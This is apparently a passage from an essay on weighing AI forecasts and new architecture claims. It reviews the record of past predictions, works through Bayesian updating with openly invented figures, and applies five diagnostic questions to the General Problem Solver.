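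People remember the boldest forecasts and sometimes exaggerate them. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and traced many of them to their original sources. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and grossly exaggerated a robot's abilities, so the quotation is poor evidence of what researchers believed.

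Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, since in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as flexible physical work. This defence is weak because comparative advantage means being relatively better at some jobs than at others, and people would still have one if machines did everything better. Simon's qualification was about who would do which jobs, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

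Cautious researchers left fewer records of their views. Most early AI papers made no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write one. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 42% said it would take more than 50. Some of the early optimism may have worn off by then, but the answers were still much more cautious than the famous quotations.

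Collections of forecasts have a similar problem. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people interviewed by one blogger. Forecasters also err in both directions. Levermore (2023) checked experts' 2016 predictions and judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

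Neural networks show how badly a count of failures can mislead. After Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969, funding for neural networks "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Anyone counting failures in 1975 would have included them, although nobody had yet seriously tested networks with many layers. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had guessed that recognising patterns might require a computer in which no single component has a simple job, which fairly describes a trained network.

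Most other proposals were never tested at scale either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inventors have announced 50 architectures, five were tested at scale, and one of those succeeded. The success rate is 2% if the untested ones count as failures and 20% if they are left out. The 20% figure is probably too high, because people tend to test the designs that look most promising. The next table shows how much the starting figure matters.

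| Starting chance | After the puzzles | After the forecast | After a second, independent test as strong as the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 27% | 90% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 66% | 98% |

Two people who start with 0.1% and 5% confidence in a proposed architecture will still disagree strongly after one good test. A second good test will bring them much closer, and arguing about the record of past claims is unlikely to do as much.

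### Five questions to ask about a demonstration

Few people will attach numbers to every announcement. These questions check for the most common reasons why a wrong architecture gives a good demonstration.

1. *What did people supply by hand?* Rules, representations and settings chosen for the task may have produced the result without the main idea.
2. *What does an ablation show?* If the score hardly drops when somebody removes the main idea, the result is no evidence for it. An ordinary transformer, for example, came within about five points of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.
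3. *Who ran the held-out test?* Inventors can leak answers into a system without meaning to, especially if it has read much of the internet. The data scientist John Hawkins suggests a strict remedy. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, would train a system only on material from before a discovery, such as the paper that introduced Bitcoin, and see whether it could produce equivalent work from the same earlier sources.
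4. *What happens with more computation?* A series of sizes shows whether the design improves faster than existing ones, and lets the inventors make a forecast that can fail.
5. *What result would count against the idea?* If the inventors can explain every outcome, no outcome supports them. They should answer this before the test.

### Applying the questions to the General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver is a fair case to consider because there was better evidence of its breadth than there was for most of its successors. It compared its current state with its goal and looked for steps to reduce the difference, and by 1969 it had handled eleven kinds of task.

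People supplied a great deal by hand for each task, including the list of possible steps and the ranking of differences. With that much help, a system built on a wrong theory of intelligence could easily have passed.

John McCarthy later remarked that the simplest search program can solve a well-described river-crossing puzzle. This is close to an ablation, because it means the demonstrated program's main idea was unnecessary on that task. The idea may have helped more with logic or integration. Testing this would have required giving a plain search program the same hand-written material for all eleven tasks.

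The program's developers chose the tasks and wrote the descriptions, so there was no held-out test. Outsiders could have picked a twelfth task and described it using only the manual. That test would have shown how much of the success depended on Ernst and Newell's skill at setting up problems.

More computation would have helped less than people hoped. The 1963 version could hold at most about 160 goals. If every goal led to two smaller ones and the program had to keep them all, it could store seven full levels. Ten times the memory would have allowed only ten levels. The method was supposed to avoid searching so widely, but its developers needed to measure its search on problems of several sizes to find out whether it did so on larger ones.

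It was also hard to count the program's failures against the idea, because its defenders could blame the table of differences that somebody had written for the task. But if the program really contained the general part of problem solving, each new task should have needed less new material than the one before. If the twelfth task had needed as much as the first, that would have been strong evidence against the idea.

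A generous reader in 1969 might have expected a result like this 90% of the time if the architecture was right and 30% if it was wrong. With these invented figures, the result would raise the probability that the architecture was right from 1% to about 3%. That was enough to justify running the twelfth task and the comparison with plain search, both of which would have taken few resources.
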